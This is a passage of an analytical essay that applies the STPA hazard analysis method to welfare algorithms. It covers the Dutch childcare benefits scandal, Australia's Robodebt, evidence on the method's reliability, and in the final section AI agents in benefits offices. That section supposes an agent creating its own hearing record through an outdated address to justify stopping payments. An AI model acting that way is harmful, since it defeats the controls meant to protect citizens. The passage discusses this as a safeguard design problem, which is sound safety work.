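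Enbergs gathered official documents and news reports and used a language model to search them. For each question, the software selected the 20 most similar passages, and the model summarised them into an answer. This makes a large archive manageable, but the software can miss relevant passages and the model can summarise them wrongly. The thesis contains at least one misreading. It says FSV had to serve 225 use cases, but the supplier's specification in the appendix lists about fifty and gives 225 as a score for the amount of work. The three mechanisms in the conference paper do not depend on this figure, and their key details come from a 2021 investigation by the accountancy firm PwC for the government.

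The omissions matter more. Enbergs largely takes policy as given, and so treats the rule that could turn €500 of missing receipts into a €10,000 debt as part of the system's surroundings, not as something to redesign. The analysis of FSV also contains little about how officials selected childcare agencies for investigation, although many parents came under suspicion this way.

### One database, several standards

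Several parts of the Tax Administration entered signals in FSV, including the divisions for private individuals, small businesses, large companies and benefits. Each followed its own procedures. Caseworkers could not tell who had registered, changed or acted on a signal. Enbergs and colleagues call this a lack of control coordination, in which several controllers perform the same function without a common standard.

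The supplier's specification suggests that FSV mixed suspected fraudulent tax returns with requests for information and tip-offs from the public. One planned function would turn a tip-off into an entry for a suspected fraudulent return. The functions for creating these entries were "must have", while those for deleting them were only "should have". Software projects often set priorities this way, but a database of suspicions needs a reliable way to remove wrong entries.

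This failure began at the tactical level, where managers decide what a signal means and who may change it. They had made the small-business division the owner of a system that many others used. Caseworkers at the operational level then had to base decisions on entries they could not interpret. Two kinds of feedback were missing: a log of changes, and reports from caseworkers to the system's owner about unclear or outdated signals.

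An owner with authority over all the divisions could have required a source, a reason and an expiry date for every signal, and the software could have rejected entries without them. A log alone would have recorded the confusion without preventing it. The benefits division also shared some signals with other public bodies before verifying them, so correcting FSV later would not have corrected the copies those bodies held.

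### The watch list that trained the risk models

The Tax Administration also kept a monitoring list of people it suspected of fraud or gross negligence. If a new signal concerned someone on the list, a risk model flagged it and a caseworker examined the file by hand. Until 2019, the Tax Administration also used data from the list to train and test the models. People stayed on the list for an average of 4.8 years.

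Suppose that 100 of 1,000 listed families and 100 of 1,000 unlisted families make a mistake each year. Officials check every listed family but only 50 of the others, so they find 100 mistakes in the first group and about five in the second. A model that learns from the number of mistakes found will treat listed families as 20 times as risky, and officials who follow it will check similar families more often.

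Dividing the number of mistakes by the number of checks would reveal the error, since five mistakes in 50 checks is the same rate as 100 in 1,000. For a fair comparison, the Tax Administration would have had to check a random sample of unlisted families and record every result, including checks that found nothing. In this account, the models never received such results, and the results they did receive partly reflected earlier suspicion.

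The extra checks took place at the operational level, but the loop depended on tactical choices about what data to train on and when to remove someone from the list. Enbergs records that the fraud team kept people on the list even after evidence in their favour emerged, and stopped its scheduled clean-ups too soon. A rule that entries lapse after a year unless an official adds new evidence would have limited the damage to each family. Keeping the list out of the training data would have prevented old suspicions from affecting other people's scores.

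Enbergs and colleagues describe this as a runaway feedback loop, a process that amplifies its own effects. The design made such a loop possible, but the average of 4.8 years shows only that people remained under suspicion for a long time. To demonstrate amplification, the researchers would need to show that scores or fraud findings rose as the models learned from the list. They give no such figures, so the size of the effect is unknown.

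### How a request for checking became proof of fraud

Some files were marked "1x1", which meant that the person's case needed individual assessment. Caseworkers at the national debt collection centre thought it meant that fraud had been proved, and refused these people a personal payment plan. The mark did not establish guilt in either of the two Delft accounts, but they differ on how files received it. In the conference paper, files received it by default before a manual assessment, while in the thesis, caseworkers could assign it when they suspected fraud.

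The misunderstanding was expensive for families because a payment plan could release them from whatever they still owed after 24 months. Suppose a family owes €20,000 and can spare €100 a month. With a plan, it pays €2,400 over two years instead of the full €20,000, which would take more than 16 years at that rate.

In this case, two controllers had different process models of the same mark. The collection centre had no direct access to FSV and worked from lists that the benefits division sent. Its system could not properly record the reasoning behind a decision. The centre also did not tell the benefits division how it had handled the marked cases, so the people who knew what "1x1" meant had no chance to notice the mistake.

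The harm occurred at the operational level, in the handover between two offices, but managers could have prevented it by using separate codes for "assess individually" and "fraud established". The "fraud established" code should have required a date and a reference to a decision. Managers could also have compared the number of refused payment plans each month with the number of established fraud cases. If the collectors had refused 2,000 plans and the benefits division had established fraud in only 200 cases, the difference would have been a reason to investigate.

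Enbergs also proposes using "dummy data", fictitious cases with a known correct outcome. A test household with a "1x1" mark and no finding of fraud could have exposed the problem before it affected real people. Enbergs points out that dummy data can test officials' decisions as well as algorithms, though the two people who evaluated the proposal understood it as a way to test algorithms.

This mechanism has the strongest evidence of the three. It involves a specific misunderstanding that leads directly to a specific harm.

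The mechanisms could also affect the same family one after another. In a hypothetical case, a division enters an unverified tip-off, which puts the family on the monitoring list. The extra checks find a missing receipt. Under the law, the missing receipt creates a debt for the whole year, and the collectors read "1x1" as fraud and refuse a payment plan. The tip-off may have been harmless when it arrived, but each office treats the previous one's output as more certain than it was.

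Better information would not have solved everything, because managers did not always heed what they were told. Enbergs records that when staff reported a large backlog, managers in the benefits division ordered more output. In March 2017, Sandra Palmen, then a senior legal adviser at the Tax Administration and now the state secretary responsible for compensation, wrote in a memo that the agency had acted wrongly towards one group of parents and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow the advice.

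### Robodebt: similar harm without machine learning

Australian unemployment benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's data showed income over longer periods, often a whole year. Robodebt spread that income evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and has no income for the other half, when they receive benefits. They report everything correctly. Their income averages A$1,000 a fortnight over the year's 26 fortnights, so they appear to have hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits.

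Officials had sometimes used averages before, but they had also examined discrepancies themselves and could ask employers for pay records. Under Robodebt, recipients had to explain discrepancies, sometimes with payslips from several years earlier. If they did not respond or could not find the evidence, the agency could use the average to calculate a debt. At its height, the scheme started roughly 20,000 reviews a week, about as many as officials had previously carried out in a year.

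In November 2019, the Australian government conceded in court that a debt based on averaged income was unlawful. In 2021, the judge who approved a class-action settlement found that the government had wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it.

The fullest account of Robodebt is the *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023). Catherine Holmes, the former judge who led the inquiry, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission could compel testimony and obtain confidential documents, so it had much better evidence of what officials knew than the Delft researchers had for the Dutch case.

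The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that lawyers had raised concerns before the scheme began. In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, advised that the law did not allow debts to be based on averaged income in this way. The Department of Human Services, which made the payments, went ahead with the plan. The proposal that reached cabinet in 2015 said that no change in the law was necessary and did not explain the use of averaging.

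More warnings followed in 2017, when Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled in several cases that averages did not prove a debt. An appeal might have produced a binding ruling, but the government did not appeal or change the scheme. Decisions at that level of the tribunal were not public, so other recipients could not easily learn of them. In 2018, an outside law firm gave the Department of Social Services draft advice that raising debts from averages was unlawful. The department left the advice in draft, and the scheme continued for more than a year.

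### What recurs and what the three mechanisms miss

| Dutch mechanism | Did it recur in Robodebt? | Level | Intervention that might have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divisions changed the same signals under different standards | Partly: two departments shared responsibility for the scheme, but did not edit a common set of signals | Strategic and tactical | One official has to confirm the legal basis before launch |
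| The watch list trained the risk models | No: the formula did not learn from earlier debts | None | None needed for this mechanism |
| Debt collectors read a provisional mark as proof | Yes: the agency treated an average as actual income | Tactical and operational | Software refuses to create a debt without fortnightly pay records |

The clearest parallel between the two cases is the mismatched process model. A difference between tax data and reported income can be a good reason to ask questions, just as "1x1" was a reason to look at a file. In both countries, officials treated a reason to check as the result of a check. This happened on a larger scale in Robodebt because the error was part of the scheme's design and applied to everyone whose income varied.

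The cases match uncoordinated control less closely, and calling both "poor coordination" hides a difference between them. The Dutch divisions disagreed in practice about what to record, probably without realising it. The Australian departments had legal advice that identified their disagreement, and one of them proceeded anyway.

Robodebt had no counterpart to the watch list, and its method caused widespread harm without one. Budget pressure reinforced the scheme instead. The government had included the expected savings in its budgets, so anyone who questioned the scheme also threatened money that ministers were counting on. That pressure made warnings unwelcome, but it did not make the formula more likely to flag people it had already flagged.

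The largest gap in the three mechanisms is that they don't cover disregarded advice. In each Dutch mechanism, someone lacked information that another office had or could have collected, so a log or a report would have helped. The Australian departments had the information but disregarded it. STPA can represent this failure, because its fourth step covers why a controller might receive feedback and still act unsafely. But supplying more feedback, the obvious remedy when feedback is missing, may not help when earlier warnings have been disregarded.

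The more promising remedies are those that officials cannot easily avoid. If a tribunal rejects an agency's method, parliament could require the agency to appeal or comply within a fixed period, and to publish the ruling either way. Cabinet proposals could include the final legal advice in full. The royal commission recommended steps in this direction, including an end to leaving inconvenient legal advice in draft and a better system for identifying important tribunal decisions. Palmen's memo suggests that the Netherlands needed similar safeguards.

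The consequences in Australia also took years. In 2024, the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had breached the code of conduct 97 times in total. The National Anti-Corruption Commission first declined to investigate six people referred by the royal commission, but reversed that decision in February 2025. In September 2025, the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

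### How much the comparison proves

STPA gave Enbergs and colleagues a clear way to organise failures that PwC had largely documented already, and it connected each one to possible safeguards. They did not show that analysts would have found these failures in 2013 or that the Tax Administration would have corrected them. The evidence therefore supports a more modest claim than theirs, which is that the study demonstrates STPA's effectiveness in "identifying and addressing" complex interactions in welfare systems.

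The analysis of the Dutch scandal was done in hindsight, and the three mechanisms it identified are standard problems in the safety literature. The comparison with Robodebt has the same weakness. Anyone who looks for a mismatched process model in a scandal will probably find one, since large organisations are full of small misunderstandings. Neither analysis includes an agency that had similar databases, lists and handovers but no scandal, so they cannot show how often these conditions lead to serious harm.

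Existing documents would allow a better test. Researchers could give analysts who do not know the case the 2013 specification for FSV and the organisation's procedures from that time, along with similar material from an uneventful system. They could then count how many of the later failures the analysts predicted and how many false alarms they raised. Dutch analysts would be likely to recognise the scandal, but this would probably be less of a problem with analysts elsewhere if the researchers removed the names.

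The proposed safeguards have had even less testing. Enbergs suggests monitoring 17 assumptions on which safety depends, for example that the workload is normal and that different offices understand the process in the same way. If an assumption failed, the agency would act before anyone was harmed. Enbergs invited 16 people to evaluate the proposals. Two of them, both researchers, took part in a one-hour workshop.

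Robodebt also raises doubt about whether foreseeing a flaw is enough to prevent harm, which testing analysts' foresight can't settle. The Australian government had an accurate warning about the scheme's central flaw before launch. A hazard analysis that reached the same conclusion would have stopped the scheme only if someone had the power to stop it and a reason to do so.

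## Where the method breaks down

### When people disagree about the loss

Even an accurate warning, like the one about Robodebt, is of little use if the people who receive it do not regard the predicted outcome as a loss. In aviation they almost always do, because a crash harms passengers, crew and airline alike. Segeren and colleagues point out that system safety developed in fields with this consensus, whereas in welfare the meaning of "safe" is politically disputed. The six losses they list include benefits that people wrongly receive and benefits that entitled people never use, and STPA offers no way to decide which is worse.

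The ranking of losses can reverse the rule that STPA produces. Two municipal councils could apply it to the same process for new claims and reach opposite rules because each put a different loss first.

| | Council A | Council B |
|---|---|---|
| First loss | A household receives a benefit without being entitled to it. | An entitled household goes without money. |
| Hazard | The municipality pays a claim that it has not verified. | The municipality withholds a benefit without proof that the household is not entitled. |
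| Safety constraint | The municipality must not pay until it has verified every fact. | The municipality must not withhold payment until it has disproved the claim. |

Both councils have followed the manual. Yet when an income record is missing, Council A's rule forbids payment and Council B's requires it.

Suppose 1,000 claims lack an income record, 900 of these households are entitled to €1,200 a month, and checking takes a month. Council A withholds payment until the check is done, so 900 entitled households wait a month for a total of €1.08 million. Council B pays during the check, so €120,000 goes to 100 households that have no right to it. Council A's rule is better only if a euro wrongly paid is considered more than nine times as bad as a euro paid a month late, and engineers cannot derive that ratio from the control structure.

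In STPA, Leveson leaves the choice of losses to the stakeholders. Rismani and colleagues see an advantage in writing the losses down first, because it makes people discuss which harms have priority. Engineers can also reduce the conflict between delayed and wrong payments by making checks faster. If checking took a week instead of a month, both the delayed and the wrongly paid amounts would fall by about three quarters.

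Discussing how to rank the losses works well as long as the discussion ends in agreement. If it does not, whoever commissioned the analysis will probably choose the ranking. That choice then appears in a specification as a "safety constraint", and a caseworker or judge may mistake it for a technical necessity when voters could change it. Analysts can guard against this by recording who ranked the losses and who objected.

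### Too wide to be specific

Segeren and colleagues needed a wide scope because harm in Dutch social security often arises between agencies, but this scope made the later steps harder. They left out specific constraints, and their control structures were too complex to print in the article, which lists six general features instead. They warn that an analysis of many organisations can become saturated with controllers, actions and feedback.

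The work grows much faster than the number of organisations. Five organisations have 20 possible one-way channels between them, and fifteen have 210. If analysts check each channel for the four types of unsafe control action, the number of questions rises from 80 to 840, even with each organisation treated as a single unit. Many of the channels will not exist, but analysts still have to find out which ones do.

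Hazards also become too broad to act on. "Flawed information is used in algorithmic systems" is probably true of every benefits agency on any given day, so reversing it produces a rule that no manager could follow. A developer can prevent a more specific hazard, such as "The agency applies a concession for low wages to other kinds of income", which describes the Wajong error.

The usual remedy is to start with a broad picture and then examine parts of it in detail, as the researchers did with their separate diagrams of UWV and SVB. An analyst can go further by choosing a single loss and including only the organisations that can affect it, which might reduce fifteen organisations to three.

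Zooming in works well for a harm somebody already suspects. But the wording of the loss determines which agencies the analysis includes. The Tax Administration is left out if the loss is that UWV pays the wrong amount, but it is central if the loss is that a household's total income falls below the legal minimum. An analyst who had never heard of the effect on allowances would have little reason to choose the second wording. Zooming in is therefore least reliable for unforeseen effects between agencies, which were the reason for the wide scope. Segeren and colleagues acknowledge that such choices make the analysis partly subjective, and they used interviews to guide theirs.

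### Politicians, courts and voters as controllers

Calling parliaments, courts and voters "controllers" suggests a common purpose that they do not have. A thermostat has one goal, but a parliament contains parties that want opposite things, and its majority can change at the next election. A court decides the dispute in front of it and has no general duty to prevent the next one. Voters choose between whole packages of policies every few years, and most of them never learn how an office handles claims.

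Parties at the same level also have power over one another. *Interaction-Oriented Software Engineering* (2012), which deals with software that independent parties use to interact, states that "No central controller enforces constraints in a sociotechnical system." The paper proposes describing a system by the commitments the parties make to one another, including what each message between them counts as. If each party instead builds its own interpretation into its software, a change by one has to reach all the others. The Dutch agencies that exchange income data have this problem. Under the paper's approach, an agency that supplies an income figure would commit to a definition of income and to announcing any change.

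STPA can handle much of this. Analysts can draw several controllers with different goals acting on the same process, and conflicting commands are among the causes they look for in step 4. They can also write a commitment between two agencies as a constraint on both. Changing goals are harder to handle. Segeren and colleagues describe algorithmic harm in welfare as a "wicked problem", one that has no solution acceptable to everyone and changes while people work on it. If priorities change, an analysis may be out of date before anyone acts on it.

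A government may want the outcome that the analyst calls a hazard. Suppose 10,000 households are entitled to a supplement of €100 a month, and a long form leads 2,000 of them to give up, saving the state €200,000 a month. A minister who wants that saving has a clear goal, the power to act, an accurate model of how people respond and good feedback. These meet the usual conditions for control very well, but the goal contains no safety constraint. Better feedback could increase the harm by revealing which question on the form deters the most people.

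Analysts can respond by moving up a level and treating the minister's decision as the process that courts and parliament should control. That helps if the policy is unlawful. Nouws and Dobbe's idea of treating arbitrary power as a hazard helps too, but a harsh rule can be clear, predictable and properly enacted. In that case, the analysis can supply evidence, but the opposition, journalists and voters would have to be willing to use it.

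### What a map leaves out

De Troya and colleagues concede that system maps cannot tell the human story, and that methods such as STPA impose a particular understanding on the systems they describe. An arrow labelled "decision" looks the same whether the citizen had a friendly conversation or spent six weeks fearing eviction. One of the two ombudsman researchers who helped to map Avola said that their work was about "the human interest" and that mapping systems was "a completely different way of thinking". The other noticed that contact between citizen and caseworker was "the only human connection" on the map.

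Every map omits things, so the difficulty is recognising which omissions are harmful. *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (De Troya, Kernahan and colleagues, 2025) uses "misabstraction" for a simplified description that leaves out something critical and causes trouble when people use it. Designers first take a problem out of its setting and simplify it. They then bring a solution back into that setting, where the factors they ignored still apply.

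Their example is a tender in which UWV sought a supplier for software to match job seekers with vacancies. The tender had 17 documents, of which the researchers analysed the six on system requirements. They describe each omission in five parts, as in this case:

1. **Frame:** the problem lies in the algorithm, as opposed to daily operations, the organisation or the law.
2. **Missing factor:** the tender promises better search results but sets no measure of quality.
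3. **Misalignment:** UWV expects useful matches, while the supplier has no such requirement to meet.
4. **Limitation:** the software can satisfy the contract and still make poor recommendations.
5. **Consequence:** some groups of job seekers may see fewer suitable vacancies without anyone noticing.

The researchers also found an omission in each of the other three frames. Caseworkers could suggest corrections, but it was unclear whether the software would show them why it had proposed a match. The tender provided no complaints route for job seekers. It covered privacy law in detail but did not mention discrimination law. These are predictions, because UWV had not yet acquired the software. The agency's existing complaints procedure might also make up for the missing complaints route.

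The five-part description is useful for reviewing an STPA map, but it has a similar weakness. Reviewers can only look for missing factors they think of, and the researchers accept that their framework may not reveal them all. They also argue that people with power decide what counts as relevant, often without realising it. The academics who merged the Avola participants' six maps into one held some of that power.

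Publishing the separate maps alongside the merged one would keep disagreements visible. Analysts could also attach a citizen's account to each loss scenario, which would restore some of what the ombudsman researchers missed. Apart from producing the diagram, the mapping was useful because it gave participants a chance to question one another and the researchers.

### Whether STPA finds more hazards

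An incomplete map would still be worth making if offices that used STPA harmed fewer people. Published comparisons measure something easier to measure than harm, usually the number of hazards or requirements analysts write down.

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared STPA with two older methods. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts list how each component can fail and what would follow. In fault tree analysis (FTA), they start from an accident and work back through the combinations of events that could cause it. Each of three groups of seven students used every technique once, on a different system each time: train doors, anti-lock brakes or an aircraft collision warning system. The students received two hours of training per technique.

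| Technique | Share of all requirements found | Share of requirement types found | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| FTA | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |

STPA took about 23 per cent longer than FMEA but produced about 36 per cent more requirements, so by this measure the extra time was worthwhile. The measure is weak, however, because the first column shows each technique's share of everything the students wrote down, not the share of real hazards they found. A long list of trivial requirements would also have scored well. Each percentage is also based on only three group reports, written by students with little experience of safety analysis.

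Other engineering studies have broadly similar findings. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* concludes that STPA is a better choice than functional hazard analysis for systems with a lot of interacting software. Torkildson (2018), in *Empirical studies of methods for safety and security co-analysis of autonomous boat*, found that STPA with a security extension could reveal more hazards than a method based on failure modes, but could take longer. *Hazard Analysis of Collision Avoidance System using STPA* describes the effort of applying STPA to a car's collision-avoidance system as "moderate".

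A study in mining was less favourable to STPA. In *Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining*, Hassall, Seligmann and colleagues describe three one-day workshops, each with eight or nine people from the industry. Participants tried four methods on hypothetical cases and found no single method sufficient. They gave the highest overall rating to SAfER, in which analysts consider the strategies people might use in a situation, such as following the procedure, copying a colleague, guessing or putting the task off. STPA was narrower but good at revealing gaps in the design of controls. The comparison may have been unfair to STPA, because each method got about 75 minutes and STPA came last in the day.

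### Whether analysts agree

A long list of hazards is less convincing if another analyst would have written a different one. In *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods in Human Factors*, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2022) tested whether analysts got consistent results when they repeated an analysis and how well their predictions matched a reference standard. STPA users identified the most risks, but their consistency and accuracy were weak to moderate. The researchers found no significant difference between STPA and two other methods that examine whole systems.

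The evidence on CAST, STPA's counterpart for analysing past accidents, is slightly better. Hulme and Stanton's *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* compared CAST with two alternatives, using 180 hours of analysis by 30 experts. Agreement between analysts was weak to moderate for all three methods, but significantly higher for CAST than for the other two. Hulme, Stanton and colleagues' *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?* tested accuracy and concluded that these methods needed more research before people could use them with confidence.

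Combining several people's analyses may help. In *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, Dallat and Salmon studied a rival to STPA and found that individuals did poorly but their pooled analyses were significantly more accurate. Experts also reviewed apparent false alarms and judged some to be credible risks. A municipality could have two people analyse its eligibility tool separately and then compare results, which would take roughly twice the hours. The improvement may not be as large for STPA.

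*STPA Primer*, an introduction to the method, fairly points out that researchers have scientifically evaluated few of the traditional techniques, most of which are more than 50 years old. The lack of evidence is therefore no reason to prefer FMEA. But a benefits office has other options, such as spending the same hours re-examining a random sample of refusals, and this argument is no reason to choose STPA over those.

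There is even less evidence from government. Neither the Avola study nor the social security study reports that a public body changed a system because of the analysis, even though the social security study took place inside the data protection authority.

A proper test would take a lot of staff time. Suppose some municipalities used STPA while others spent equal time on an ordinary review, and the researchers wanted an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in wrongful refusals from 5 to 4 per cent. They would have to re-examine about 6,700 refusals in each group. At 15 minutes per file, that is more than 3,300 hours for both groups, and they would need even more files because decisions within one office tend to resemble each other. A national audit office could spare the staff for this, but a single municipality could not.

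### The dispute over Safety-II

The Danish safety researcher Erik Hollnagel objects to concentrating on hazards. He calls the view that safety means as few things as possible going wrong Safety-I, and it leads people to study failures. Under the alternative, Safety-II, safety means as many things as possible going right, so people should study ordinary work. Real conditions never quite match the procedure, and workers make small adjustments to keep things running. Most of these adjustments succeed and a few fail. Rules that eliminate the adjustments may therefore remove what made the system safe.

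Leveson replied in a 2020 paper, *Safety III*, that Safety-I bears little resemblance to what safety engineers have done for decades. They design systems to work safely from the start, rather than simply waiting for failures and counting them. Leveson therefore sees Safety-II as a response to a caricature and proposes a systems approach in place of both.

Leveson's argument about the aim is stronger, at least for public benefits. An office that decides 98 per cent of 50,000 claims correctly does very well if safety is measured by how often things go right, but it still makes 1,000 mistakes. Those mistakes may fall mostly on people with irregular incomes or a poor command of the language. Studying only the 49,000 correct decisions would not reveal that pattern.

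Hollnagel's point about ordinary work is a useful criticism of how people apply STPA. Without caseworkers at the Avola workshops, the control structure could miss a habit such as phoning applicants before a refusal, and managers who relied on it might cut the time caseworkers need for those calls. Analysts can avoid this by watching caseworkers handle routine files before drawing the control structure. The high rating for SAfER in the mining workshops is another modest reason to examine how people respond in practice.

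### Adding a number

An STPA can leave an office with forty constraints and no estimate of which would prevent the most harm. Risk engineers normally provide one by listing accident scenarios with their likelihood and consequences. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *The Missing Variable*, argue that such calculations neglect the interaction between people, technology and organisation. They propose an extra factor, sociotechnical alignment (STA):

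R = STA × {(s, f, c)}

Here R is the risk, s is a scenario, f is its likelihood and c is its consequences. STA is above 0 and at most 2. A value of 1 leaves the risk unchanged, a lower value means good alignment reduces it, and a higher value means poor alignment increases it. STA depends on three further scores, for the technology (such as how clearly developers explain its limits), the operators (such as their competence) and the organisation (such as its safety culture).

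The researchers illustrate this with a system for refuelling ships with liquid hydrogen. AI software warns operators when leaking gas is about to reach a flammable concentration, so they can act before an automatic shutdown. In a conventional calculation, adding a monitor for the AI and a check on its input data lowers the risk because the software misses fewer leaks. With the new factor included, the risk might rise if the additions confuse operators. This is a sensible warning, but the example contains no numbers for STA.

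The earlier fraud example shows how the factor might work in a benefits office. Careful reviewers left 392 innocent people under investigation, and reviewers with automation bias left 784. If careful review corresponds to an STA of 1, automation bias alone raises it to the maximum of 2. Reviewers who cleared nobody would leave 980 people under investigation, 2.5 times the baseline and above the scale's maximum.

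If an office has measured those effects, it can put them directly into the likelihoods and does not need STA. Otherwise, it is guessing. Flehmig and colleagues acknowledge that conventional equations can already include social factors implicitly, and that they have not formally validated their variable or decided how to measure and weight its parts. For now, the variable is more useful as a reminder to consider social factors than as a way to rank forty constraints.

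### AI agents that take many steps

An AI agent carries out a task as a series of actions, choosing each one based on what has happened so far. In a benefits office, it might search registers, write to applicants, update files and propose decisions. If it chose among eight actions at each of ten steps, it could follow more than a billion different sequences. It might also pass work to other agents that the analysts left out of their diagram of the control structure, and a supplier's update could change its behaviour overnight. A diagram that took months to draw may therefore no longer match the system.

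STPA does not require analysts to examine every sequence of steps an agent might take. Checking eight actions against the four types of unsafe control action gives 32 questions regardless of the number of steps, although each question can involve many contexts. Constraints can also apply at the point where an action affects a citizen. For example, payment software can reject any stop order that lacks a hearing record, whether a caseworker or an agent sent it.

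That protection fails if the agent can create the record. For example, it might copy an outdated address from a register, send the hearing invitation there, record the lack of a reply as a refusal to attend, and propose a stop. Each action would be within its powers, and the payment software would find the required record. The agency must therefore also prevent any agent that can propose a stop from writing the evidence that permits one.

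Direct evidence on language-model agents is scarce. The closest case in PHASE is the software that sets insulin doses without a person approving each one, which Rismani and colleagues could represent as a controller in the usual way. But that software's main action is to choose a dose, whereas an agent allowed to "send a letter" could send a friendly reminder or a threat of prosecution. A short list of permitted actions therefore reveals much less about what a language-model agent might do. The method should suit agents with a few narrow powers reasonably well, but it will be much less informative for one with open access to email and case files.

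Frequent updates increase the time the method takes. Rismani and colleagues note that models retrained on new data keep changing, and recommend repeating the analysis and monitoring for new hazards. If a full analysis took 150 hours and the supplier updated the agent every month, repeating it each time would take 1,800 hours a year, which is more hours than one full-time official can work. An agency could reserve the full analysis for updates that give the agent new powers and run a fixed set of test cases for the rest.

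An agent can do harm even without gaining new powers. A new version might ask applicants for extra documents twice as often as the old one, which would delay payments even though each request was permissible. Requiring the agent to pass the file to a caseworker after one request would contain this problem with less work than another analysis.
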